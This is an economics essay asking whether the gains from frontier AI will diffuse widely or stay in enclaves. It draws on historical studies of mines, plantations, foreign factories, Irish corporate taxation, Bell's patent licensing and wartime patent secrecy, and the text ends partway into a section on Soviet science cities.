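# Will the gains from frontier AI spread through economies or stay in enclaves?

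## What an enclave is, and why the question arises for AI

In development economics, an enclave is a productive sector with few economic ties to the economy that hosts it. The usual examples are foreign-owned mines and plantations in poor countries. A mining company could bring in its own machinery and engineers, ship the ore abroad for processing and send the profits to shareholders in London. The district around the mine would stay about as poor as before, even if the mine's workers produced as much as miners anywhere. By contrast, Canada's wheat boom at the start of the twentieth century drew in capital and settlers, and the farmers' rising incomes gave other industries a growing market.

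Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, comes from a few companies in the United States and China. These companies spend heavily on equipment and employ few people for their size. Their models may make many people more productive, or they may mostly enrich the companies, their suppliers and their investors. Nobody knows yet which will happen, or in which countries. But economists have argued about the same problem in older industries since 1950, and their terms fit AI surprisingly well.

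### Leakage and linkages

The classic statement of the problem is Hans Singer's *The Distribution of Gains between Investing and Borrowing Countries* (1975, reprinted from a 1950 article). Singer argued that foreign-built export industries were part of their host countries only geographically, and that economically they belonged to the investing countries. An investment ordinarily has second-round effects. The builder's suppliers take on staff, the staff spend their wages in nearby shops, and some of them learn a trade and later set up on their own. When a company from an industrial country opened a mine in a poorer one, the profits and much of the spending went to the industrial country, so most of these effects occurred there.

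Singer never denied that both sides gained from the trade. Looking back in 1984, he said his subject was how those gains were divided, which the value of a country's exports does not show. The relevant measure is "retained value", the part of export revenue that stays in the country. The rest is leakage, which leaves the host economy as payments for imports, remitted profits or foreign wages. Royalties and management fees paid to a parent company abroad are also leakage, even though they appear in the accounts as ordinary costs.

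In *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958), Albert Hirschman called the ties that Singer had found missing "linkages". He advised poor countries to favour industries with many linkages, since one such industry would create pressure to start others. Economists soon applied the idea to exporters of raw materials. Countries that exported copper grew very differently from countries that exported coffee, and the usual macroeconomic variables did not explain why. In 1977 Hirschman extended the concept to cover such cases, bringing the kinds of linkage to four.

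A backward linkage is the sector's buying from local suppliers, as when a mine orders timber or repair work nearby. A forward linkage is other producers' use of the sector's output, as when a local smelter buys the ore. A consumption linkage is the local spending of the sector's wages and profits. Hirschman expected these incomes to be spent on imports first, and a domestic producer to start making a good once its market was large enough. A fiscal linkage is the tax that the state collects and spends elsewhere, either directly through royalties and export duties or indirectly through tariffs on the imports that exporters buy with their incomes.

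Knowledge is a fifth channel through which gains can leave a sector, alongside purchases, use, local spending and tax. A mechanic who leaves the mine to open a garage brings skills that the garage never paid for, which economists call a knowledge spillover. Edward Horesh's 1978 study of Ghana, *Where have all the Linkages Gone?*, recounts why earlier writers gave skills such weight. The development economist Hla Myint had described peasants who exported more of a crop by using spare land and time with their old methods. Their expansion eventually had to stop because they had learned nothing that would lower costs or help anyone else.

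Linkages can also do harm. Export earnings may pull in imported cloth that ruins local weavers, and an export crop may draw labour away from growing food. Horesh also complained that the extended concept is hard to measure. One could read the 1958 linkages off a table of what each industry buys from the others, but the 1977 version counts any activity that creates pressure to start a new one, and that pressure isn't recorded in any table.

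Economists disagree about why some sectors have strong linkages and others weak ones. Horesh reports that Robert Baldwin, comparing mines with plantations in 1963, blamed technology. He argued that large-scale production made it cheaper to do the related work in rich countries, and that plantation methods taught workers no new skills. Richard Caves suggested in 1971 that Canada's success might owe more to Canadians' education, institutions and savings. On Baldwin's view, a sector's production methods largely determine how much it helps the surrounding economy, whereas on Caves's view the same sector could be an enclave in one country and start general growth in another.

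### A mine that sells $100 of ore

How much a host economy keeps depends heavily on the terms. In an invented example, a foreign company sells $100 of ore. It spends $42 on imported equipment and supplies, $8 on local purchases and $10 on local wages, which leaves a profit of $40. The state taxes profit at 20 percent, or $8, and the company sends the remaining $32 abroad. The host economy keeps $26 from local purchases, wages and tax (8 + 10 + 8).

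Now the government renegotiates. It requires the company to buy locally $16 worth of the supplies it used to import, and it raises the tax on profit to 50 percent. The table shows the effect of each change alone and of both together.

| Where the $100 goes | Original terms | More local purchasing | Higher tax | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported equipment and supplies | 42 | 26 | 42 | 26 |
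| Local purchases | 8 | 24 | 8 | 24 |
| Local wages | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tax | 8 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Profit sent abroad | 32 | 32 | 20 | 20 |
| **Kept in the host economy** | **26** | **42** | **38** | **54** |

The host's share has more than doubled, although the mine produces no more ore and pays no higher wages.

The figure of $54 is too high, though, because some of the money first paid to local suppliers and workers is then spent abroad. A local supplier may resell foreign drills, for example. If suppliers import half the value of what they sell and workers spend $4 of their $10 on imported goods, the host keeps 4 + 6 + 8 = $18 under the original terms and 12 + 6 + 20 = $38 under the new ones. Local suppliers may also charge more. If the company pays $20 at home for what it used to import for $16, its profit before tax falls from $40 to $36 and the state collects $18 instead of $20,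 so the suppliers gain partly at the treasury's expense. Hirschman noticed a similar trade-off in real commodities, where a country can usually have some linkages only by doing without others. A company that once sent home $32 and now sends home $18 may also decide to dig somewhere else, leaving the host with nothing.

The original description of an enclave fit Ghana's mining industry. Horesh estimated that profits and the savings that foreign staff sent home may have taken more than a third of the industry's gross export earnings, not counting the cost of imported machinery. European staff alone received about 19 percent of the wage bill in 1960.

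### Taxing the enclave

Of the two changes in the table, the tax rise looks easier to carry out because it needs no local firm that can make mining supplies. Hirschman argued in 1977, as Horesh summarises it, that fiscal linkages are strongest in enclaves because the other linkages are missing. A tax on cocoa affects a great many farmers, as well as the traders and shopkeepers who live off them, whereas a tax on a foreign mine that buys little and employs few people has hardly any local opponents. Horesh calls such a sector a "friendless enclave".

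If that is right, a sector with almost no other ties to its host country could still benefit it greatly through tax revenue. Hirschman doubted that it usually would. He thought that where tax is easy to collect, the money tends to arrive before the state has worked out what to invest in, so it sits idle or goes into wasteful projects.

Ghana's figures for 1960 do not support even the first half of the claim. Taxes took about 7 percent of the 56 million cedis in mineral exports, or some 4 million, and over 30 percent of the 135 million in cocoa exports, or more than 40 million. Both industries paid roughly 80 cedis in tax per worker, although on these figures mining exported about four times as much per worker. One country in one year cannot refute a general claim about enclaves, but it does show that a government may tax an enclave lightly even when taxing it would be easy.

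Addison and Roe (2024) raise a different objection in *Extractive industries*, a paper for the United Nations University's institute for development economics. They think governments have become too attached to treating enclaves as a source of revenue, a habit they call the "enclave mindset". Governments with this mindset concentrate on collecting and spending the money and neglect local firms and jobs, as happened, in their view, during Tanzania's gold boom in the 1990s. When the ore runs out, the district has little to fall back on. Excessive taxes may also deter new investors. Addison and Roe grant that many mines are remote and specialised, but insist that some link to the local economy is nearly always possible, even if a mine only shares its electricity with nearby towns.

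### Where frontier AI resembles a mine, and where it does not

The same paper lists enclave traits that any industry can be compared with: few ties to the local economy, foreign owners who send profits home, a narrow range of products exported with little processing, specialised equipment that the host country cannot make, and output per worker so high that there are few jobs.

Much of this fits frontier AI fairly well. Few companies can raise the capital to train the strongest models. Most of the money goes into data centres full of specialised processors. American companies design most of these processors but Taiwanese factories make most of them, so even the United States imports much of the equipment. A data centre employs many people during construction and few once it runs. AI companies also keep some of their best models for their own staff or selected customers. Unlike a mining company,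 which has little reason to hoard its best ore, an AI company can use its best model for its own research and so become the main user of its own product.

The comparison with mining fits AI's product less well. Ore goes to smelters, while a general-purpose model can go into legal work, programming, teaching, medicine and accounting, often within the same week and with no freight to pay. A smelter uses up the ore it buys, but a model can serve another customer with some extra computing. More than a billion people already use AI, most of them far from the companies that made it, and no mine has ever had that many direct customers.

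This changes the arithmetic of the $100 mine, which left out the gains from use and from knowledge. In another invented example, an accounting firm in Accra pays an American company $1,000 a year for an AI service that saves it $4,000 in costs. Ghana does badly on the test of retained revenue, because the whole $1,000 leaves the country, apart from any sales tax. Yet the firm is $3,000 better off, and if it has competitors, some of that gain will reach its clients as lower fees. For a country that buys AI, the share of revenue that stays at home measures only part of the gain, and probably the smaller part.

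Several things could still shrink the $3,000. The firm may buy access to the service but save nothing because it doesn't change how it works. Economists reserve the word diffusion for productive use, which takes skills and management that many firms lack. The $4,000 may also be the wages of two junior clerks who now have to find other jobs. And if the American company has no serious rival, it can raise the price to $3,900 and take nearly all the gain. Most of that $3,900 would be rent, income above what a resource needs to earn to stay in its present use. Cheap alternatives limit how far the price can rise, so much depends on how much better the best models are than open or inexpensive ones.

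### Use, income and control

Whether the gains from AI "spread" involves three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether firms and workers across the economy put AI to productive work. The second is who receives the income and savings, through higher wages, larger profits, more tax revenue or lower prices. The third is who controls the models, including who decides which ones exist, who may have them, at what price, and who can take them away.

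Income from Ghana's cocoa reached farmers across the country, but hardly anyone there used cocoa as an input, because processing took place abroad. A state-owned mine that exports raw ore would keep income and control at home and still have no local use. AI is more likely to follow the opposite pattern. If a company sells a good model cheaply to everyone, use of the model spreads very widely and customers keep part of the income as savings, but the company keeps control. If the company instead publishes the model's parameters, so that others can run and adapt it, much of the control over that model spreads too, though the developer may earn little from it.

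Control matters even when the other two have gone well. Singer came to think that prices in commodity trade depended on bargaining power and on who controlled marketing and processing, as well as on supply and demand. The Accra firm's $3,000 also depends on a price that someone else sets. If every accounting firm in Ghana came to rely on the service, use would have spread about as far as it could, but the supplier's power over the firms would be at its greatest.

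How much a country can gain from frontier AI also depends on whether it hosts the developers. If AI companies form an enclave in the United States, Americans outside the sector will gain little from it, but they can still apply for jobs in it, buy shares in it and vote for politicians who will tax it. In a country with no frontier developer, no frontier company buys supplies, pays wages or owes much tax on profits, so three of the five channels are nearly closed. The country can still use the product, if the companies and their governments allow it, and learn from published research and open models. It can also put a sales tax on subscriptions, a smaller counterpart to the tariffs that Hirschman counted as indirect fiscal linkage.

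Some countries fall in between. They host a foreign company's data centre but have no say over the models that run in it. Their position is much like that of the old mining countries. The equipment comes from abroad, the profits go abroad, and there are few permanent jobs. The government has to bargain over the tax terms and over electricity, the main thing the data centre buys locally.

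## Historical studies of mines, plantations and foreign factories

Horesh's figures for Ghana show how much of the mines' income left the country, but not whether the mines made people nearby better off. To find that out, economists need a comparison group, such as similar firms that had no dealings with the foreign company, or households just outside its land. Since the 1990s they have found usable comparison groups for foreign factories, a gold mine and a banana company. The results differ too much to say whether foreign companies generally help the places where they operate, but they give a fairly good idea of what the effect depends on.

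### Factories and their local competitors

When a foreign factory opens, local firms that make the same product seem well placed to learn from it, because they can copy its methods or hire people it has trained. Governments that offer tax holidays to foreign investors often count on such learning.

Harrison and Aitken (1999), in *Do Domestic Firms Benefit from Direct Foreign Investment?*, tested whether foreign investment made domestic factories in Venezuela more productive. Many earlier researchers had compared industries at a single date and found that those with more foreign investment were more productive. But foreign companies may simply choose productive industries, so Harrison and Aitken followed the same plants over time. An earlier version of the study, Aitken and Harrison's *Do domestic firms benefit from foreign direct investment?*, covered more than 4,000 firms between 1975 and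 1989. Plants with foreign shareholders were more productive, although this result was reliable only for small plants. Plants with no foreign shareholders became less productive as foreign investment grew, and the net effect was small.

Part of the measured fall in productivity may have come from lost sales. A factory with fixed costs of $1,000 that sells 100 units carries $10 of those costs on each unit. If a foreign rival takes 20 of its sales, it carries $12.50 and looks less productive, though its workers and machines are as good as before. So local firms in Venezuela may have learned something from the foreign plants, but not enough to make up for the customers they lost. Buyers who switched to the foreign plants presumably gained something too, but a study of factories' productivity doesn't measure that.

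Wages followed a similar pattern. According to the news bulletin SUNS (1997), a study by Aitken, Harrison and Robert Lipsey found that foreign investment in Mexico and Venezuela was associated with higher pay only in the foreign-owned firms. Venezuela was not unusual. *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?* (Javorcik 2004) reviewed firm-level studies of Morocco, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria, Romania and Poland that found either no benefit or a loss for domestic firms in the same industry. Similar studies of Britain and the United States found gains.

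Kevin Gallagher and Lyuba Zarsky describe a more complete enclave in *The Enclave Economy* (2007), a study of the electronics industry around Guadalajara in western Mexico. After Mexico opened to trade, American electronics companies and their assembly contractors built large plants there. The plants hired and exported a great deal, but they imported nearly all their components, and most of the Mexican electronics firms in the area shrank or closed. After 2001, when demand slumped, companies moved much of the work to China. Gallagher and Zarsky blame the government for expecting foreign investment to create local suppliers by itself. But they studied only one city, and cheap imports reached Mexico at the same time as the foreign plants, so some of the local firms might well have closed anyway.

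### Suppliers

Javorcik suspected that spillovers were more likely to reach a multinational's suppliers than its competitors, where economists had been looking. A multinational has good reason to keep its methods from competitors, but it gains if its suppliers make better parts. A Czech maker of aluminium castings for cars told her that after it won its first foreign customer, the customer's staff came for two days a month for some time to improve its quality control. The firm said it then used the improved methods on production lines that served other customers, and made fewer defective parts.

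To see whether this was common, Javorcik turned to Lithuania, where the statistical office surveyed firms every year. For 1996 to 2000 she had between 1,900 and 2,700 manufacturers a year. The survey did not record who sold to whom, so she estimated each industry's exposure to foreign customers from a table of what industries sell to one another:

exposure of industry *j* = sum over customer industries *k* of (share of *j*'s output sold to *k*) × (foreign share of *k*'s output)

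Suppose sugar refiners sell half their output to jam makers and half to chocolate makers. If foreign-owned firms make none of the jam and half the chocolate, the refiners' exposure is ½ × 0 + ½ × ½, or 25 percent.

Javorcik then checked whether domestic firms became more productive as their industry's exposure rose. A rise of 4 percentage points was associated with about 15 percent more output from the same labour, materials and capital. This estimate is imprecise and only just passes a lenient statistical test, but comparisons over two and four years instead of one gave larger estimates with stronger statistical support. Competitors of the foreign firms showed no reliable gain, much as in Venezuela.

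The gains came from foreign projects with a Lithuanian co-owner, while wholly foreign-owned projects had almost no measurable effect on their suppliers. Javorcik attributes this to local partners already knowing local suppliers. In a survey in neighbouring Latvia, over half of the partly foreign-owned firms bought inputs locally, compared with 9 percent of the wholly foreign-owned ones. But she found no difference between majority and minority foreign ownership, and even the gap between shared and full ownership could have been due to chance when she used her preferred method on purely domestic suppliers. A law forcing foreign companies to take local partners might not have the same effect as voluntary partnerships.

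A more basic weakness is that Javorcik knew which industries sold to foreign firms but not which suppliers did. Foreign companies may also have been drawn to places where suppliers were already improving. She ended her paper by hoping that someone would find data on individual suppliers.

### What happens after the first contract

Everyone doing business in Costa Rica must report to the finance ministry each customer and supplier with whom they trade more than about $4,200 a year. Alfaro-Ureña, Manelici and Vasquez (2022), in *The Effects of Joining Multinational Supply Chains*, used these reports to find 3,697 domestic firms that first sold to a large multinational between 2010 and 2015. These firms were small, with 17 workers on average, and the multinational typically accounted for about a fifth of their sales in the year they first sold to it.

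Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues followed each new supplier's sales, staff and productivity from four years before its first contract to four years after. They compared these changes with those at firms in the same narrow industry and province, most of which never sold to a multinational. Before the contract, the future suppliers were growing no faster than the other firms. Four years after the contract, relative to the year before it, they had 33 percent higher sales and 26 percent more workers, and they produced 4 to 9 percent more from the same inputs.

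A big customer makes any firm bigger, so the suppliers' sales to everyone else help show whether they also got better. These sales fell by 19 percent in the year of the first contract, probably because a firm of 17 people can't serve a large new customer and all its old ones. By the fourth year they were 20 percent above their starting level, mostly thanks to new customers. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues made the same comparison for firms that had begun selling to the government, a large domestic company or a domestic exporter. Those firms improved less, and by the third year they were back where they had started. In a survey, suppliers said that working for a multinational had led them to reorganise their management, improve their products and gain a better reputation.

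The main threat to this evidence is that a firm may win the contract because it is already about to improve, say because it has hired a better manager. But the results did not change when Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues left out firms that had recently hired a new manager, or anyone from a multinational. They also held when the study compared winners and losers for 31 contracts where a government agency had drawn up the shortlist. Without data on prices, the study could not fully rule out that some of the productivity gain was higher profit margins, though the multinationals seem to have bargained hard. A bigger gap, for the country as a whole, is that the study did not add up the effects on everyone, and a supplier that grows by 26 percent may have hired people away from other Costa Rican firms.

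The Costa Rican records also make it possible to test the industry-level method that Javorcik and many others had to use. Industry-level exposure to multinationals predicted less than 1 percent of the actual sales links between firms. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues found a significant effect on productivity when they used the actual links, but no significant effect when they used industry-level exposure. An industry-level study may therefore miss a real effect.

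Tomáš Havránek and Zuzana Iršová's *Estimating Vertical Spillovers from FDI* (2011), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of earlier studies, had already shown that such estimates range from strongly positive to negative. Some of the variation came from how researchers set up their models, and journals had favoured larger estimates. After correcting for both, Havránek and Iršová still found a sizeable average gain for firms that supply foreign companies, but only a small one for firms that buy from them. Javorcik's general finding has therefore held up better than her estimate of 15 percent.

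### Customers

The factory studies are least encouraging about forward linkages, the channel that matters most for countries that buy AI. Javorcik measured how much of each Lithuanian industry's inputs came from foreign-owned firms in Lithuania. A rise in that share mostly had no detectable effect on the productivity of the firms that bought the inputs, and some of her estimates showed a decline.

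She suggests that foreign owners who bought Lithuanian suppliers improved the products and raised prices, so local customers paid more for features they could not use. The accounting firm in Accra could end up in the same position.

Still, the comparison with AI is loose. Javorcik's measure leaves out imports, and an AI service bought from an American company is an import. Her data also cover only five years, which may be too short for firms to reorganise around a better input. A general-purpose model has far more uses than Lithuanian chemicals, so forward linkages may well be stronger for AI, though the historical studies provide little evidence of this.

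### A gold mine that began to buy locally

Yanacocha, near the city of Cajamarca in the northern Andes, is the largest gold mine in Peru. Around 2000 it adopted a policy of buying and hiring more locally. The hypothetical mine made much the same change, but in Cajamarca economists could also trace the money to households.

In *Natural Resources and Local Communities* (2013), Fernando Aragón and Juan Pablo Rud used household surveys to compare incomes in and around the city with incomes farther away, before and after the mine's local demand grew. Real incomes, meaning incomes adjusted for local prices, rose near the city but did not rise in the same way farther off. Households with no direct tie to the mine also gained, including farmers who sold food in the city as it grew richer.

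With their design, any other change that favoured the Cajamarca area after 2000 would look like an effect of the mine. The mine was also producing more gold in those years, so the effects of the new policy and the larger output are hard to separate. Income is only part of how a mine affects its neighbours, and a family could earn more because of the mine and still oppose it. CAO (2021), the ombudsman for the World Bank Group's private-sector projects, describes a roundtable it convened to settle conflicts between Yanacocha and the surrounding communities.

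### Workers who could leave

The United Fruit Company of Boston is a notorious example of a foreign enclave. It grew bananas across Central America, ran its own railways and ports, and held a concession covering nearly a tenth of Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984. Its workers had to live on the plantations, where it was the only employer. Yet Méndez and Van Patten (2022), in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, found that the company raised living standards on its land and that the gain persisted after it left.

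The company had picked flat, low ground near the coast, so simply comparing banana land with other land would be misleading. Méndez and Van Patten therefore used one stretch of the boundary that depended little on the company's choice of land. In 1904 a decree settled a dispute by drawing the line along the Reventazón River. Splitting existing plots would have been expensive, so officials assigned each plot whole to one side or the other, and the line wandered back and forth near the river. The law also barred the company from buying the land on the government's side. Households just inside and just outside this line had similar land, but only those inside lived under the company.

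In a 2020 draft of the paper, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten estimated that households inside the line were 29 percent less likely to be poor in 1973, and that only 56 percent of the gap closed over the next four decades. In their 2019 draft, the corresponding figures were 26 percent and 63 percent, so the estimates depend somewhat on the method. Poverty here means lacking basic needs such as adequate housing, sanitation or schooling.

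The company's spending on schools, hospitals and roads probably explains most of the gap. It spent more per pupil and per patient than the government did, sometimes twice as much. It did so to reduce labour turnover, because coffee growers paid well at harvest time and workers who had saved a little tended to leave. A company report from 1925 concluded that "we must take an interest in our people" to keep them. Where the land nearby suited coffee, and workers could therefore earn more elsewhere, households were less likely to be poor decades later.

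Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten built a model of where people live and work to estimate the effect on the whole country. In the model, the company raised national welfare by 2.9 percent, but would have lowered it by 6 percent if workers had been half as willing or able to move. Both figures depend on the model, and nobody has observed a Costa Rica with less mobile workers. The predicted loss fits evidence from places where employers could hold workers by force. Studies of forced mining labour in colonial Peru and forced rubber collection in the Congo have found lasting harm.

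The United Fruit case gives some support to Caves's view that an industry's effect depends heavily on its host economy. The same banana business could have done good or harm, depending on what other jobs workers could take. But a company only has to compete for workers if it needs many of them. United Fruit employed about 7 percent of Costa Rica's labour force on average, and a data centre will never employ close to that share.

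### Taxing profits in Ireland

Ireland is the clearest modern case of an economy that gains from foreign companies through tax. American technology and drug companies have put factories, offices, patents and other intellectual property there. Profits on the intellectual property count towards Irish gross domestic product (GDP), though most belong to shareholders elsewhere.

Suppose an American company moves a patent to its Irish subsidiary, which earns €100 million from it in a year and employs nobody. The subsidiary deducts €60 million for the patent's falling value, leaving a profit of €40 million. It pays 15 percent of that, or €6 million, in Irish tax, and the other €34 million belongs to the parent company. Ireland's GDP rises by €100 million. Its gross national income, which subtracts profits owed to foreigners, still rises by €66 million, because the €60 million was never counted as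 profit. Ireland's statistics office therefore also publishes modified gross national income, which subtracts the €60 million and some similar items. By that measure Ireland's income rises by only the €6 million in tax.

For this reason, Irish GDP is far larger than modified national income and greatly overstates Irish living standards. Yet corporation tax has brought in a great deal of money for the state, mostly from foreign companies. Ireland has thus raised revenue even from activities that barely touch the local economy, which Hirschman thought possible but Ghana in 1960 did not do.

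No one can say what Ireland would have collected without the multinationals, or how much of its growth came from membership of the European market and an educated, English-speaking workforce. Part of the revenue comes at the expense of countries where the companies would otherwise have declared their profits. A few companies pay a large share of the tax, so the state's finances depend on decisions made in American boardrooms. Other countries could copy the policy only up to a point, since a company can move each patent to just one of them.

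### Conditions for linkages

The studies point to five conditions that make a foreign-owned sector more likely to benefit the economy around it. The quality of the evidence varies widely from one condition to another.

| Condition | Main evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The sector buys locally | Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues on Costa Rica; Aragón and Rud on Yanacocha | Causal, from changes over time measured against similar firms or other districts |
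| Local partners share ownership | Javorcik on Lithuania | Correlation, sensitive to how ownership is divided |
| Local suppliers are capable | Costa Rica, Lithuania and Guadalajara | Mostly comparison of cases |
| Workers can leave | Méndez and Van Patten on United Fruit | Causal for the company's local effect and, less firmly, for outside jobs; a model for the national effect |
| The state can tax | Ireland and Ghana | Comparison of cases |

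The other evidence on purchasing partly depends on capable suppliers. The Costa Rican firms that went on to sell to multinationals already had 19 percent more workers than others in the same industry and province. The government's matchmaking agency scored firms on whether they were ready for such customers, including whether anyone there spoke English. Gains were largest for manufacturers and for firms that supplied something central to the multinational's product. Javorcik chose Lithuania partly because it had about 2,000 scientists and engineers in research per million people, close to South Korea's figure and more than ten times Brazil's. This suggests that the Costa Rican gains would not automatically appear in a country whose firms cannot meet a multinational's standards, though it doesn't prove that skill makes linkages form, since no one compared otherwise identical places with more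 and less capable firms.

The matchmaking agency doesn't explain Costa Rica's success either, as it arranged only about 1 percent of the links between domestic firms and multinationals. Multinationals have strong reasons to buy from foreign suppliers. Many can import into Costa Rica free of duty, and their usual suppliers often follow them into a new country. A data centre operator that brings in its own processors, cooling systems and specialist contractors would be doing the same. Local firms would then get the construction, security and maintenance work, and how much they learned would depend on how demanding that work was.

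## Historical studies of closed technology

A multinational that teaches its Costa Rican suppliers gets better parts in return, but the owner of a valuable technology often has no such reason to teach anyone and keeps its methods to itself. Frontier AI companies mostly do the same, so this section looks at how know-how has spread from closed organisations in the past, and who was able to use it. Much of the best evidence comes from the middle of the twentieth century, when governments intervened heavily in who could have new technology. The United States opened one company's patents to other firms, while keeping thousands of others secret. The Soviet Union put many of its scientists in special towns, and for a decade it also supplied China with whole factories.

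### Bell's patents

In the early 1950s the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran nearly all of the long-distance telephone network in the United States and most local networks. Within its group of companies, the Bell System, Bell Laboratories did the research, Western Electric made the equipment, and the local operating companies bought it. The laboratories worked on basic science and weapons as well as telephones, so more than half of Bell's patents were mainly useful in other industries. Many of them went unused. A federal investigation in 1934 had found that Bell used fewer than half of the roughly 9,000 patents it controlled.

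In 1949 the US government sued to split Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied against a break-up, and in January 1956 the two sides settled through a consent decree. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications. It also had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and later ones for a reasonable fee. Before the decree, licensees had paid 1 to 6 percent of the price of what they sold. Companies that could offer useful patents in exchange got better terms, but new firms rarely had any.

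*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) uses patent citations to measure what inventors did with this freedom. A patent that builds on an earlier one has to cite it even if the earlier one is free to use, so citations by other companies give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The study compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents owned by others, matched by year, technical class and number of citations up to 1949. The table shows the average number of citations a patent received each year from companies other than its owner.

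| Citations per patent per year | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |

Citations fall as patents age. If citations to Bell's patents had fallen as much as citations to the others, Bell's patents would have received 0.115 citations a year (0.179 − 0.064). They received 0.135, which is 17 percent more. The second period starts in 1955 because Bell had already proposed the licensing by then and inventors could expect it.

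The increase is small in absolute terms, at about 940 extra citations across all 7,820 patents in six years. Watzinger and colleagues put the value of the extra patents at up to $5.7 billion, but that assumes none of those inventions would have existed without the decree. Still, the decree seems to have caused the increase. General Electric, Westinghouse and two other companies already had agreements with Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new, and they cited Bell's patents no more than before. That makes it unlikely that citations rose only because Bell's fields were about to grow quickly.

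Newcomers gained most from the 1956 decree. Inventors and companies with few patents, who had filed their first within the past ten years, cited Bell's patents 32 percent more than they otherwise would have, compared with 6 percent for everyone else. Former Bell employees and their co-inventors did not drive the rise, since their citations fell relative to the comparison group. This suggests that people with Bell connections had privileged access before 1956 and that the decree let everyone else catch up.

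Almost none of the increase came in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Any firm could now make a telephone using Bell's patents, but Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones to the network. A witness told Congress that a licence was "rather a useless thing" for a firm with nowhere to sell the product. The published version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) again found a lasting rise in innovation, and only outside telecommunications. Attributing this difference to Bell's control over its customers assumes that free patents would otherwise have helped every industry about equally. But telecommunications was not short of ideas, since Bell kept patenting there as fast as before.

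Bell's own research built on its old patents a little less, but this loss was much smaller than the gain elsewhere. However, Bell was an unusual company to force into sharing. It was a regulated monopoly whose permitted profits did not depend on royalties, and the decree kept it out of the industries where its patents proved most useful, so sharing them did not help its competitors. An AI company that sells a model to law firms can also launch its own legal product. If a government made it share its models, it would lose the kind of sales Bell was barred from making, and might spend less on the next model.

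### Teaching the transistor

Bell had already opened its most important invention to other companies. This was the transistor, which switches and amplifies electric current and was invented at Bell Labs in 1947. In 1952 Bell offered standard licences for $25,000, which counted towards future royalties, probably to look reasonable while the lawsuit went on. It also ran a nine-day course for almost 40 companies, which included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. The course taught practical manufacturing techniques that were not in any patent.

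*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) applied the same matching method to the transistor patents and found that citations jumped after 1952, especially from inventors in other technical fields. Companies that had attended the course increased their patenting most relative to what they had done before, but most of the additional inventions came from people who had not attended. Later royalty cuts made no visible difference, which suggests that being able to get a licence on the same terms as everyone else mattered more than its price.

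Estimates for the transistor are less reliable than those for Bell's patents as a whole. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that citations rose 52 percent, but they caution against taking the figure literally because hardly any comparison patent could have been as promising as the transistor.

Individual cases also suggest that knowledge spread from Bell Labs through departing staff and licences. Gordon Teal, who had improved the transistor there, left for Texas Instruments, and William Shockley, one of its inventors, left to start a company in Palo Alto. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, later attributed the rise of Silicon Valley to both Bell's liberal licensing and these departures. Sony, then a struggling Japanese firm, bought a licence in 1953 and by 1957 was selling a pocket radio that became a worldwide success. These cases don't show how many firms would have failed without someone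 like Teal, or how many bought a licence and made nothing of it.

### Patents under secrecy orders

During the Second World War the American government kept some inventions secret, the reverse of what it later did to Bell. From July 1940 the Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it might help an enemy. The applicant got no patent, had no right of appeal and faced up to two years in prison for disclosure. By 1945 the office had issued about 11,200 such orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, for inventions that ranged from radar and code machines to synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

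Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the archives of three wartime agencies to identify about 8,500 of the secret patent applications. He first compared firms that had a large share of their applications under secrecy orders with firms that had only a few. In the early 1950s, a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all been secret was about 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that field than a firm with hardly any secret ones, after allowing for their pre-war records. Most of the gap remained in the late 1950s. Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts this, because large firms find it easier to protect inventions without patents, but small firms' patenting changed most.

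Gross also tested whether secret inventions reached the market. He searched five editions of the product catalogue of Du Pont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders, for technical words that had first appeared in the titles of wartime chemical patents. About a tenth of the words from ordinary patents appeared. Almost none of the words from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had gone. The test covered only one firm, and a rival may have sold something equally good in the meantime.

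Other inventors lost time as well. Because most orders ended together, an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from early 1945 for less than a year. Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, and these would have attracted more citations anyway, so simply comparing secret with open patents is a poor way to measure the effect of secrecy. Gross instead compared secret and open patents of the same class and year, and looked at how the gap changed as the time under secrecy grew shorter. By this measure, among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 ever to be cited. The difference came from inventions that others filed three or four years after the secret one, and disappeared among later inventions. Secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work by a few years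 without preventing it permanently. The official citation record begins only in 1947 and misses the earliest follow-on inventions, so Gross also counted how often later patent titles reused new words from wartime ones, and found a similar pattern in a much smaller sample.

The government's research contractors avoided most of these effects. They had a customer for their secret inventions and could ask permission to show them to military suppliers, and Gross found no drop in later citations to their patents. An AI company that gives its best model only to selected customers may create a similar division between those firms, which can keep building on it, and everyone else. His results on discouraged firms apply less well to AI, because an AI company chooses its own secrecy and profits from it.

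The secrecy orders kept inventions secret, as the government intended. New technical words from secret patents were no more common in books than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped. Gross could not settle whether the orders reduced invention in the country as a whole, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were already growing fast before the war and kept growing fast after it.

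### Science cities

The Soviet Union's science cities were a clear example of research enclaves. The state founded them around research institutes, many of them military, and closed some to outsiders. Sarov, where physicists designed nuclear weapons, did not appear on maps.

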